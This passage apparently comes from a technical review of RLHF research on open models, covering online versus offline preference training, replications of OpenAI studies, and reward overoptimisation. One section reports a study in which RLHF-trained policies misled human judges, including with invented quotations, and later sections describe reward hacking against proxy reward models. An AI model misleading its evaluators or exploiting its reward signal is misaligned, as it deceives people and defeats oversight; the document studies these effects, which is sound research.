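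Later experiments tested the same idea on models with public weights, but with different sources of feedback. Tang and colleagues used T5, an older Google model family. *LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used Gemma 2B, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with offline DPO on Tülu 2 13B, so their test of online feedback also changed the algorithm.

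| Policy | Source of offline labels | Source of online feedback | Main final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | People | PaLM 2-L | People and Gemini Pro |
| T5, 770M | 11B preference model | 770M preference model | The 11B preference model |
| Tülu 2 13B | Public datasets | Reward models trained on public datasets | 11 benchmarks |
| Gemma 2B | People and GPT-4 models | Pair-RM, an open ranking model | GPT-4o and knowledge tests |
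| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model | Athene-RM-8B | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |

### The same pairs in a different order

Tang and colleagues deliberately gave the offline policy the better labels. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to predict which of two responses is better, and treated its choices as true human preference. They relabelled four public datasets with this model and trained the offline policy directly on those labels. For online training, a 770-million-parameter preference model learnt from the same labels and judged the policy's new responses. Both policies used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit.

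Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. It also reached a higher peak on all four datasets, although Tang and colleagues tuned the settings for the offline runs and kept them fixed for the online runs. More labels could explain this result, although a better labeller cannot. The online run labelled 32 new pairs at each of 4,000 updates, or 128,000 in total.

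To test that explanation, they saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained another policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences. In random order, it did little better than ordinary offline training on most of the datasets. The responses and labels were identical, so only the timing could account for the difference. After shuffling, a pair from update 3,900 might come up at update 5, when the policy would hardly ever write either response. This is the clearest evidence that fresh responses help in themselves, though they didn't have to be perfectly fresh, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

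The shuffled data worked nearly as well as online training on one dataset of chatbot comparisons. It also worked about as well when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the better response of each pair. With larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three datasets. Where the order of the data matters less, the variety of responses collected during an online run may explain more of the advantage of online training.

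Higher-quality responses did not make offline training as effective as online training. Tang and colleagues generated pairs with the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labelled them with the 11-billion-parameter model. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model or a source close to it. If a researcher can only train offline, responses from the starting policy may therefore be more useful than better responses from another model.

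They also tested whether offline policies did badly because they were poor at recognising the preferred response. The offline policies reached 60 to 70% accuracy on the preference dataset, while the online policies stayed below 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, higher accuracy was not associated with a higher win rate either.

### PPO and DPO on the same preferences

Ivison and colleagues started every run from the same Tülu 2 model. For each dataset, DPO trained on the preference pairs, while PPO generated new responses to the same prompts and scored them with a reward model trained on those pairs. Both methods therefore relied on the same original labels. The table shows average scores across six areas, including reasoning, coding, safety and instruction following. The SFT model scored 56.8.

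| Preference data | Offline DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's human comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, labelled by AI | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, labelled by AI | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered much more, with 6.3 points between DPO's best and worst datasets. PPO's average advantage of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. PPO also scored 2.9 points higher on coding but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

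A larger reward model improved the policy mainly at maths. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data, the policy's score on school maths problems rose from 53 to 58, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The larger reward model helped more when used to select from several finished responses, raising the gain over the SFT model from 5.8 to 10.3 points. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mixture of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

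PPO's advantage in this experiment did not come from better original labels. It could have come from the fresh responses, the larger number of scored responses, or the change of algorithm, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

### Ten thousand online pairs against 100,000 offline ones

Yu and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on 10,000 offline pairs, then generated responses with the resulting policy and trained it further. They tested chat on a modified version of Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult user queries. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column shows the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths.

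| Training after SFT | Arena-Hard, modified | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 54.7 |
| 10,000 offline pairs | 12.7 | 55.3 |
| 100,000 offline pairs | 14.9 | 56.0 |
| 10,000 offline, then 1,000 online | 12.7 | 55.3 |
| 10,000 offline, then 5,000 online | 13.4 | 55.3 |
| 10,000 offline, then 10,000 online | 14.6 | 55.3 |

On the chat test, 10,000 online pairs roughly matched 100,000 offline ones, though the online policy had also trained on 10,000 offline pairs. The online pairs made no difference to the knowledge and reasoning score. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy is unlikely to learn new facts from its own responses.

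The ten-to-one ratio does not isolate the value of freshness. Pair-RM labelled the online data, while people and GPT-4 models had labelled the offline data. All the online prompts came from UltraFeedback, but about two-thirds of the offline pool consisted of Anthropic's human comparisons and Reddit summaries, which are less like the Arena-Hard queries. UltraFeedback was also the best dataset for DPO in Ivison and colleagues' tests. Each online pair was the best and worst of five responses, so 10,000 pairs required 50,000 generated responses.

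The differences are also small for a test of this size. With 500 queries and a win rate near 15%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the gain from 12.7% to 14.6% could be partly luck. Yu and colleagues also generated all the online data in one round, so it was not continuously fresh.

Yu and colleagues' final training recipe used more data and a full round of 60,000 online pairs. The online round raised Llama 3 8B's score from 19.1 to 22.0 on the standard version of Arena-Hard and from 21.8 to 26.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Gemma 2B gained less than one point on both tests. They did not compare this round with another 60,000 offline pairs.

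### How fresh do the responses need to be?

Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to label the data for every method. Their offline DPO used responses from the starting policy, the kind of offline data that Tang and colleagues' results favour. Online DPO generated responses with the current policy at every update, while "semi-online" DPO generated them with a copy of the policy refreshed every 5 or 10 updates. All the DPO runs had the same learning rate, β and reference policy.

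They trained on 1,000 real chatbot prompts. In the table, a GPT-4 version from November 2023 judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Training | Generating copy refreshed | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
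| Online DPO | Every update | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved slightly less than half of online DPO's improvement on both tests. Online DPO's advantage cannot come from a better labeller, but it might come from having more labels. The runs lasted up to 1,500 updates with 32 pairs each, or 48,000 pairs in total. If offline DPO labelled one pair per prompt in advance, it reused the same 1,000 pairs about 48 times. If it kept sampling new responses from the frozen starting policy, it had as many labels as online DPO. The description of the experiment fits either procedure.

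The semi-online runs better isolate the effect of refreshing the copy that generates responses. One pass through the prompts takes about 32 updates, and the copy generates new responses for each update, so these runs had as many labels as online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and fully online training perform similarly. The AlpacaEval scores fit that conclusion, but on Arena-Hard, refreshing every 10 updates scored about 7 points lower than refreshing every update. The 95% confidence intervals are only about ±2 points, though they do not cover variation between training runs. Refreshing every 5 updates scored almost as high on Arena-Hard as refreshing every update, and refreshing every 100 made training too unstable.

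Noukhovitch and colleagues tested stale data on Pythia, also keeping the reward model and the number of labels fixed, and their results support the same conclusion.

Less frequent refreshing was enough on maths problems, where a program checked the answers. Offline DPO raised accuracy on a 500-problem test from 47.4% to 53.7%. Online DPO reached 58.7%, and semi-online DPO with a refresh every 100 updates reached 58.9%. However, Lanchantin and colleagues also replaced the reference policy during online and semi-online training but not offline training, so refreshing was not the only difference. On school maths, Li found that online training beat DPO by a larger margin, 8.9 points, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

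Online DPO and GRPO each won one of the two chat tests, which suggests that fresh training data matters more than the choice between these algorithms. Fresh responses could also explain PPO's small advantage over offline DPO in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, though nobody has tested this on their models.

The very large chat gains need some caution. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online DPO policy scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, well above the 43.5 of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model almost nine times its size. But the policy's accuracy on the 500 maths problems fell from 47.4% to 35.0% after the same training, while the 70-billion-parameter model solved 67.2%. The policy's responses also grew longer, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. AlpacaEval corrects for length, and the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, but neither step prevents a decline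 in skills that the chat prompts don't exercise.

Training on chat and maths prompts together avoided the loss. The reward model scored the chat responses and a program checked the maths answers. The resulting policy solved 57.3% of the maths problems and scored 57.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.4 after training on chat alone.

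## How closely do open replications match the original experiments?

Most of the open experiments described so far follow a procedure that OpenAI developed in 2019 and 2020 with its own models. These experiments are good evidence about that procedure only if the open versions behave like the originals. Replication fidelity, or how closely a rerun matches the original, comes in three degrees.

The closest replications reproduce the original training curves, with nearly the same values for reward, KL divergence and other measurements throughout training. A looser match has the same pattern of results, such as better summaries from larger models, but different numbers. The loosest match supports only the same conclusion, possibly with different models, data and measurements.

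If a pattern still appears after the model, data and code change, it probably did not depend on the details of the first experiment. A closer match is not always better evidence, because a rerun that copies the original exactly enough to repeat its mistakes will produce matching curves and leave the conclusion as doubtful as before.

### OpenAI's 2019 style tasks

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. In 2023, Huang and colleagues rewrote the code in PyTorch, which most researchers now use, and tried to match the training curves for both tasks.

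Even running the original code for comparison was difficult. It uses an old version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, that does not work on A100 GPUs, and it needs more memory than eight 16 GB V100 GPUs provide. Huang and colleagues could run it only on eight 32 GB V100s, which they could rent only from Amazon, at about $31 an hour. Some of OpenAI's text data was also missing or corrupted, so they substituted similar public datasets.

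The PyTorch version's curves for both tasks were nearly identical to those from the original code. This is the closest kind of match, but both programs were run in 2023. Because the data had changed, it does not show that either program would reproduce OpenAI's 2019 curves.

Matching the curves meant copying many small choices in OpenAI's old code. For example, it always generates 24 tokens, even after an end token, whereas Hugging Face's library normally stops there. To compute a variance, TensorFlow divides by the number of values, while PyTorch by default divides by one less. For nine rewards in Huang and colleagues' example, this changes the variance from 0.067 to 0.075, though the difference is negligible in a large batch. Papers rarely mention such details, so researchers could hardly have matched the curves if OpenAI had not published its code.

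### How Adam's epsilon changed the curves

One discrepancy came from the Adam optimiser. To isolate it, Huang and colleagues saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and reused them in the PyTorch version, so any large remaining difference had to come from the update.

Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Dividing by the square root of $v$ gives parameters with large and small gradients steps of similar size. A small constant, epsilon, prevents division by nearly zero. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects for this. At update $t$, the change in a parameter is

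$$-\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{1-b_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-b_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+c_t},\qquad c_t=\begin{cases}\varepsilon\sqrt{1-b_2^t} & \text{in PyTorch}\\ \varepsilon & \text{in TensorFlow.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ control how slowly the averages change. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.00001 and the usual $b_2$ of 0.999, $c_t$ at the first update is 0.00001 in TensorFlow but only about 0.0000003 in PyTorch. The two values gradually converge, and after 1,000 updates PyTorch's is about 80% of TensorFlow's.

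The difference matters most for parameters with tiny gradients. At the first update, a parameter with a gradient of 0.00001 moves by half the learning rate in PyTorch but by only 3% of it in TensorFlow. For a parameter with a gradient of 0.01, the two steps differ by only about 3%. With the same epsilon, PyTorch can therefore change the policy much more than TensorFlow does early in training.

The table compares the updates after two epochs. The KL figure is a per-token estimate of how far the policy has moved from the version that generated the responses. Each ratio is a token's new probability divided by its old one.

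| Measurement | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL estimate | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's own Adam, the KL early in training was six times the original value. Huang and colleagues then wrote a version of Adam that uses TensorFlow's formula, which brought the KL down to the original value.

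With the smallest GPT-2, the finished policy performed about the same with either version of Adam. With the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, PyTorch's Adam caused spikes in the KL divergence from the reference policy, which reached 17.5 nats in one run although the target was 6. Someone who compared only the smallest model's final results would have missed the discrepancy. Comparing training curves is therefore a good way to find errors in code, even if the exact curves are of no scientific interest.

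### The copying behaviour

Huang and colleagues did not reproduce the summarisation part of the 2019 study, in which Ziegler and colleagues found that their policies became "smart copiers". These policies mostly copied whole sentences from the text but skipped unimportant opening ones.

Huang and colleagues found summarisation too slow and brittle to pursue. One run took almost four days, which would cost about $3,000 at Amazon's prices, and used only about 30% of the GPUs' capacity. The reward rose, but the policy did not become a smart copier, and its summaries suggested that it had overfitted. This result does not show whether the cause was the new code, the replacement data or an unlucky run. The replication therefore matched the original closely on the style tasks but did not reproduce its most interesting result.

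### OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study on Pythia

A year later, Huang and a partly different team reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 summarisation study, using the same Reddit data but different models.

| | Original, 2020 | Rerun, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | GPT-3-style, 1.3B and 6.7B | Pythia, 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B |
| Learning rate | Tuned separately for SFT, the reward model and PPO | 0.000003 for all three stages and all sizes |
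| Longest human summary in the SFT data | 48 tokens | 53 tokens, because of a different tokeniser |
| Judge of the final summaries | People | GPT-3.5 |

The replication's curves could not match the originals because the base models were different. Huang and colleagues tested whether larger models did better at every stage, as in the original experiments. They trained each model size with four seeds and published the resulting models and training logs.

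The replicators had to guess some details of the original experiment, such as whether OpenAI reused posts during PPO and what score it gave unfinished summaries. The preference data may also differ slightly, since the public training set contains 92,858 comparisons, while the original paper gives 64,832.

Larger SFT models wrote summaries that overlapped more with the human ones, and larger reward models were more accurate.

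| Reward model | Accuracy on human choices | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | About 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

Accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between seeds, so differences between seeds do not explain the ranking of the three model sizes. The largest model's accuracy was a little below 73%, the rate at which two OpenAI researchers had agreed with each other.

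But accuracy did not rise with model size in every batch of test labels. In one batch, it rose from 50.8% at 1 billion parameters to 65.3% at 6.9 billion. In another, the smallest model was the most accurate, with 77.1% against 74.5% for the largest. The test data includes summaries from many pairs of models that do not appear in the training data, and some of those comparisons may be much harder than others. A rerun that used only one batch could have found the opposite effect of size.

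Huang and colleagues were puzzled that the reward models did well on pairs with the lowest confidence ratings. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 79.5% for a rating of 1, about 58% for ratings of 4 and 6, and 76.5% for a rating of 9. No pairs had a rating of 5. This pattern suggests that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, with ties in the middle. A rating of 1 would then mean high confidence, which would explain the high accuracy.

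The smallest reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 is harder to explain. It was about 40%, lower than random choices would give, although the model agreed with people well over half the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the 1-billion-parameter model learnt different preferences from GPT-3.5's. But between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on human choices rose by only 4 points while agreement with GPT-3.5 rose by more than 30, so the comparison itself may also be faulty.

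### How well the Pythia policies wrote

After PPO, win rates also rose with model size. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. This is the most direct comparison with the original study, because the same judge assessed both sets of summaries. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their 1-billion-parameter policy, the closest in size to OpenAI's, was as good.

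Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs collapsed. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Some summaries had almost no spaces between words. With β at 0.05, the KL penalties were about 2.5 and 4.3 points. Both runs still ended with a higher total reward than the others, so the reward model's scores must have risen by more than the penalties. This is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

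PPO itself worked as intended in these runs, since it found high-reward responses. Judged by reward alone, they would have looked like the best runs at that size. Because Huang and colleagues published all four seeds, readers can see that the recipe sometimes fails. The single learning rate may have contributed to the failures. It makes the experiment cheaper and easier to repeat, but it may suit the larger models better, so some of the difference between sizes could come from tuning.

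Summary length also affected the win rates. PPO summaries were usually longer than SFT ones, and GPT-3.5 chose longer summaries more often. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, PPO still beat SFT at every length. Length therefore doesn't explain all of PPO's improvement, though it probably contributed to the 80% figure. When they rescaled the rewards in each batch, an optional step from the 2019 code, the summaries became shorter and won less often, but the rescaling made little difference at equal lengths.

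The team also trained policies with DPO, which did not exist at the time of the original 2020 study, on the same comparisons in the same order. They then used each policy's log-ratios as scores and checked how often the higher-scoring response was the one people had chosen. DPO was less accurate than the separate reward model at all three sizes and with all four seeds. This may be because a reward model can change its score through its final layer alone, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

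Overall, the rerun reproduced the original pattern of results. It is weaker evidence for the original conclusion, which was about what people prefer, because GPT-3.5 judged the new summaries. But the pattern appeared with different base models, new code and almost no tuning, which suggests that it doesn't depend on anything special about OpenAI's models.

### Can RLHF teach a model to mislead people?

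In the third case, the original researchers already used open models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a policy better at convincing people that its answers are right without making the answers better. The researchers stressed that they used a standard RLHF pipeline, whereas earlier studies had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling the model to deceive.

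In their question-answering task, the policy, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. They trained the policy by PPO in separate runs with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences collected by Chatbot Arena. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to solve programming problems, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests of each program.

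People then judged 250 outputs from each policy before and after RLHF. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows how often both groups misjudged an output and how often they accepted a wrong one.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | All errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
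|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings, although people approved more of the outputs. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the effect did not come from a few gullible readers. In one example, the policy supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

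### A policy that could not read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran one of these experiments with the original code, having planned to build on the study rather than challenge it. On the question-answering task with the general reward model, they at first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward model's score rose during PPO while the policy's true accuracy fell slightly.

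The trained policies each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The SFT policy that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases. If the correct answers are evenly divided between A and B, a policy can get about half of them right this way without using the input.

The policy had little to gain from reading the stories because the code cut each one off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens required some shortening, but far less than that. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 89% of the shortened training stories and 86% of the shortened validation stories no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.

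A policy that answered all the remaining questions correctly and guessed the rest would be only about 56% accurate. The original policy started at about 52%, so PPO had little room to improve accuracy but plenty of room to make the arguments more persuasive.

The reward model could not correct this, because it received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. It therefore could not check whether a quotation was real, and had no evidence against a better-sounding argument for the wrong answer.

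Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the original paper does not mention these features of the set-up. An appendix to that paper lists the inputs at each stage of training and omits the story from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the code gave the policy the beginning of the story. A careful reader could have noticed that something was missing but could not have learnt about the 482-token limit.

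Wen and colleagues tested their code by rewarding the policy for correct answers instead of using a reward model. Accuracy improved, and people accepted wrong outputs much less often than after ordinary RLHF. The researchers took the improvement as a sign that their RLHF code was correct. It does show that PPO could increase the reward it was given, but this test would not have detected that most of the story text was missing, because the policy could still improve a little by learning from the few answerable questions or using clues in the answer options.

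### What happened with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story. That much text did not fit in Llama 2's context window, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also asked the policy to reason before choosing an answer, rather than to answer first as in the original experiment. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's prompt to include the story and describe a system for marking whether each quotation came from it.

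| Run | Model | Story for the policy | Story for the reward model | Prompts | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | Llama 2 7B | First 482 tokens | None | Original | Slightly lower than before |
| New model and prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Heavily shortened | None | New | Little better than guessing |
| Full story as well | Llama 3.1 8B | Whole | Whole | New | 72%, up from 49% |

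With the full story, the same general kind of reward model, trained on ordinary chatbot preferences, led the policy to answer more questions correctly as the reward score rose. This reverses the original result for accuracy.

The middle row of the table shows how much of the change came from the story, because it combines the new model and prompts with the original, limited context. The policy learnt little in this setup, so it needed the full story to become accurate. But its accuracy no longer fell while the reward model's score rose. Missing context therefore cannot fully explain that fall in the original experiment, although Chandna and colleagues say in their summary that it does. Llama 2 or the original prompts must also have contributed.

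Another run using Llama 3.1 with the original prompts would help separate those two explanations. Chandna and colleagues did not do it because each run with the full story needed about eight A100 GPUs for three days, or nearly 600 GPU-hours. They had also changed the learning rate and the KL penalty to suit the new model, so the table does not list every difference from the original run.

The rerun's larger limits are that it covered only one of the three settings and did not include a human study. Chandna and colleagues showed that a policy with the full story becomes more accurate, but they did not test whether people find its remaining wrong answers more convincing. A policy could become both more accurate and more convincing when it is wrong. The human results for the original policies still stand, since those policies did persuade people to accept more wrong answers. It is still unclear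 whether ordinary RLHF would produce such policies.

The programming result is the least affected. Most problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the programs, so the main fault in the question-answering task does not apply. The code limited each problem description and each program to 384 tokens, which cut off about a third of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that these limits may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to check, but they did not rerun the training to find out.

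### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues published their findings with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who ran the original experiments. Wen and colleagues say they meant the reward models to be flawed, to imitate flawed human supervision. They did not tell the policy to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. Real raters cannot check a long article in a few minutes, so the team withheld the passage from the reward model, as earlier studies had withheld it from human judges. They add that many RL libraries shorten inputs, and that developers without a large laboratory's resources may have to do the same.

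This is a reasonable defence of the reward model's missing context. People often judge arguments about texts they haven't read, and a reward model trained on such judgements would have a similar weakness. But Wen and colleagues' reward model had none of the help given to judges in the earlier studies, who could see a debate between two sides, question the model or use a tool that verified quotations, depending on the experiment.

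The reply is weaker on the policy's missing context. Time pressure on human raters is no reason to withhold the text the policy is asked about. Developers may shorten inputs to save memory, but they would normally avoid training on questions their model cannot answer. Without the text, the policy has to guess, and it can increase its reward only by making its guesses sound better.

The two sides also disagree about what "unintended" means. In their paper, Wen and colleagues presented the behaviour as a natural result of standard practice. They now describe their experiment as a model organism, a system built to show a problem so that researchers can study it, and say that intention is a matter of degree. Their experiment is good evidence that RLHF can produce persuasive wrong answers when neither model has the information it needs, but much weaker evidence that this happens when both models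 have it.

Chandna and colleagues still consider it plausible that optimising for human approval encourages models to mislead. Fluri has since joined a broader call for better evidence, *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI are not yet a sound basis for critical safety decisions.

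### Why the reruns reached different degrees of fidelity

The degree of fidelity that each rerun reached depended mainly on what the original researchers had published and how much the new team changed.

| Rerun | Published originals it could use | Same curves? | Same pattern? | Same conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2023 | Full training code | Yes, for the style tasks | For style, but not for summarisation | Not tested with new human judgements |
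| Pythia, 2024 | Data, some code and a 1.3B policy | Not possible with new models | Yes | Yes, according to GPT-3.5 |
| Misleading answers, 2025 | Training code and SFT policy | Similar in direction | Yes, with the original set-up | No, with the full story, in one setting |

Published code revealed a fault in the new version of the GPT-2 project and another in the original misleading-answers experiment, which had already passed peer review. A team that had rewritten the misleading-answers experiment from the paper's description would probably have given the policy the whole passage and gotten a different result without knowing why.

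All three original studies used human judges, but none of the three teams that reran them asked people to judge the new policies' outputs. The reruns therefore test the training procedure much better than they test claims about people. Repeating Wen and colleagues' 150-hour human study with policies that can read the full story would be the most direct way to test their main conclusion.

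## Does reward overoptimisation look the same with open models?

The two collapsed Pythia runs show that open models can overoptimise, but not how far a policy can be optimised before its true quality starts to fall, or whether a better reward model would allow more optimisation. To find out, researchers have to measure true quality at many points in many runs, which would take more human judgements than most groups can afford.

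*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the cost of human labelling by using a large reward model instead. The study used OpenAI's proprietary models, and other researchers have since used the same design with open ones.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The policy generated two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. They kept a tenth of 100,000 such comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time and tracked its gold score.

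This design suits a small budget because each label requires only one pass through the gold model. A researcher can relabel a dataset, train dozens of proxies and score every checkpoint without hiring anyone. The gold model also gives the same answer every time, so there is no rater disagreement to average out.

One example shows both overoptimisation and the limits of the design. A 12-million-parameter proxy reward model picks the best of n responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When n is 10, it picks "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When n is 100, it picks an answer about a tornado, which raises the proxy score to 0.90 but lowers the gold score to −0.34. When n is 30,000, it picks an answer about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

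The gold model prefers the pothole to the sponge, though most people would not, so a change from the sponge to the pothole counts as an improvement in a simulated study. The design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how well the gold model matches human preferences. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They add that the results might not transfer to real feedback because reward models can make similar mistakes.

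### The two fitted curves

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy's parameters alone, but it changes which responses come out. The KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so nobody has to estimate it. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

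where the second curve is for PPO. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient of the same name.) The original policy scores 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores.

For best-of-n with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 147.

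| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 | 0.80 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen responses are enough to achieve 90% of the possible gain. The decline after the peak is slow and only visible with a very large number of responses.

The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so the peak's location depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\alpha$ at 1, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.30 moves the peak from about 400 nats to about 106. PPO generally used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that works for one method is a poor guide for the other.

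The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n curve than for the PPO curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data with n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the scores up to 60,000. They chose the PPO form by trying several on the data they had. That form has an infinite slope at zero, so it must be wrong for very small amounts of training.

Both curves changed smoothly with proxy size. For PPO, the same $\alpha$ fitted every proxy, while $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy from drifting as far but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on the training settings.

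### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy would not make the gold score fall as optimisation increases. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise follow bell curves with equal variance. A response with a proxy score 2 points above average then has a gold score 1 point above average in expectation, because half of the apparent advantage is noise. Further optimisation would therefore raise the expected gold score by half as much as the proxy score.

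True reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as responses become more unusual. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may learn to always reward length, and a policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to errors of this kind.

Their formula also predicts that retraining the proxy would raise the final gold score. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy for each and unchanged coefficients, the gain is $\beta d \log k$, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. They did not test this prediction, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. The survey also reports that DPO deteriorates in a similar way at high KL.

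### The same experiment on Pythia

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) recreated the experiment with open models. The policy was Pythia 1.4B, and the proxy reward models were cut-down Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model, AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts.

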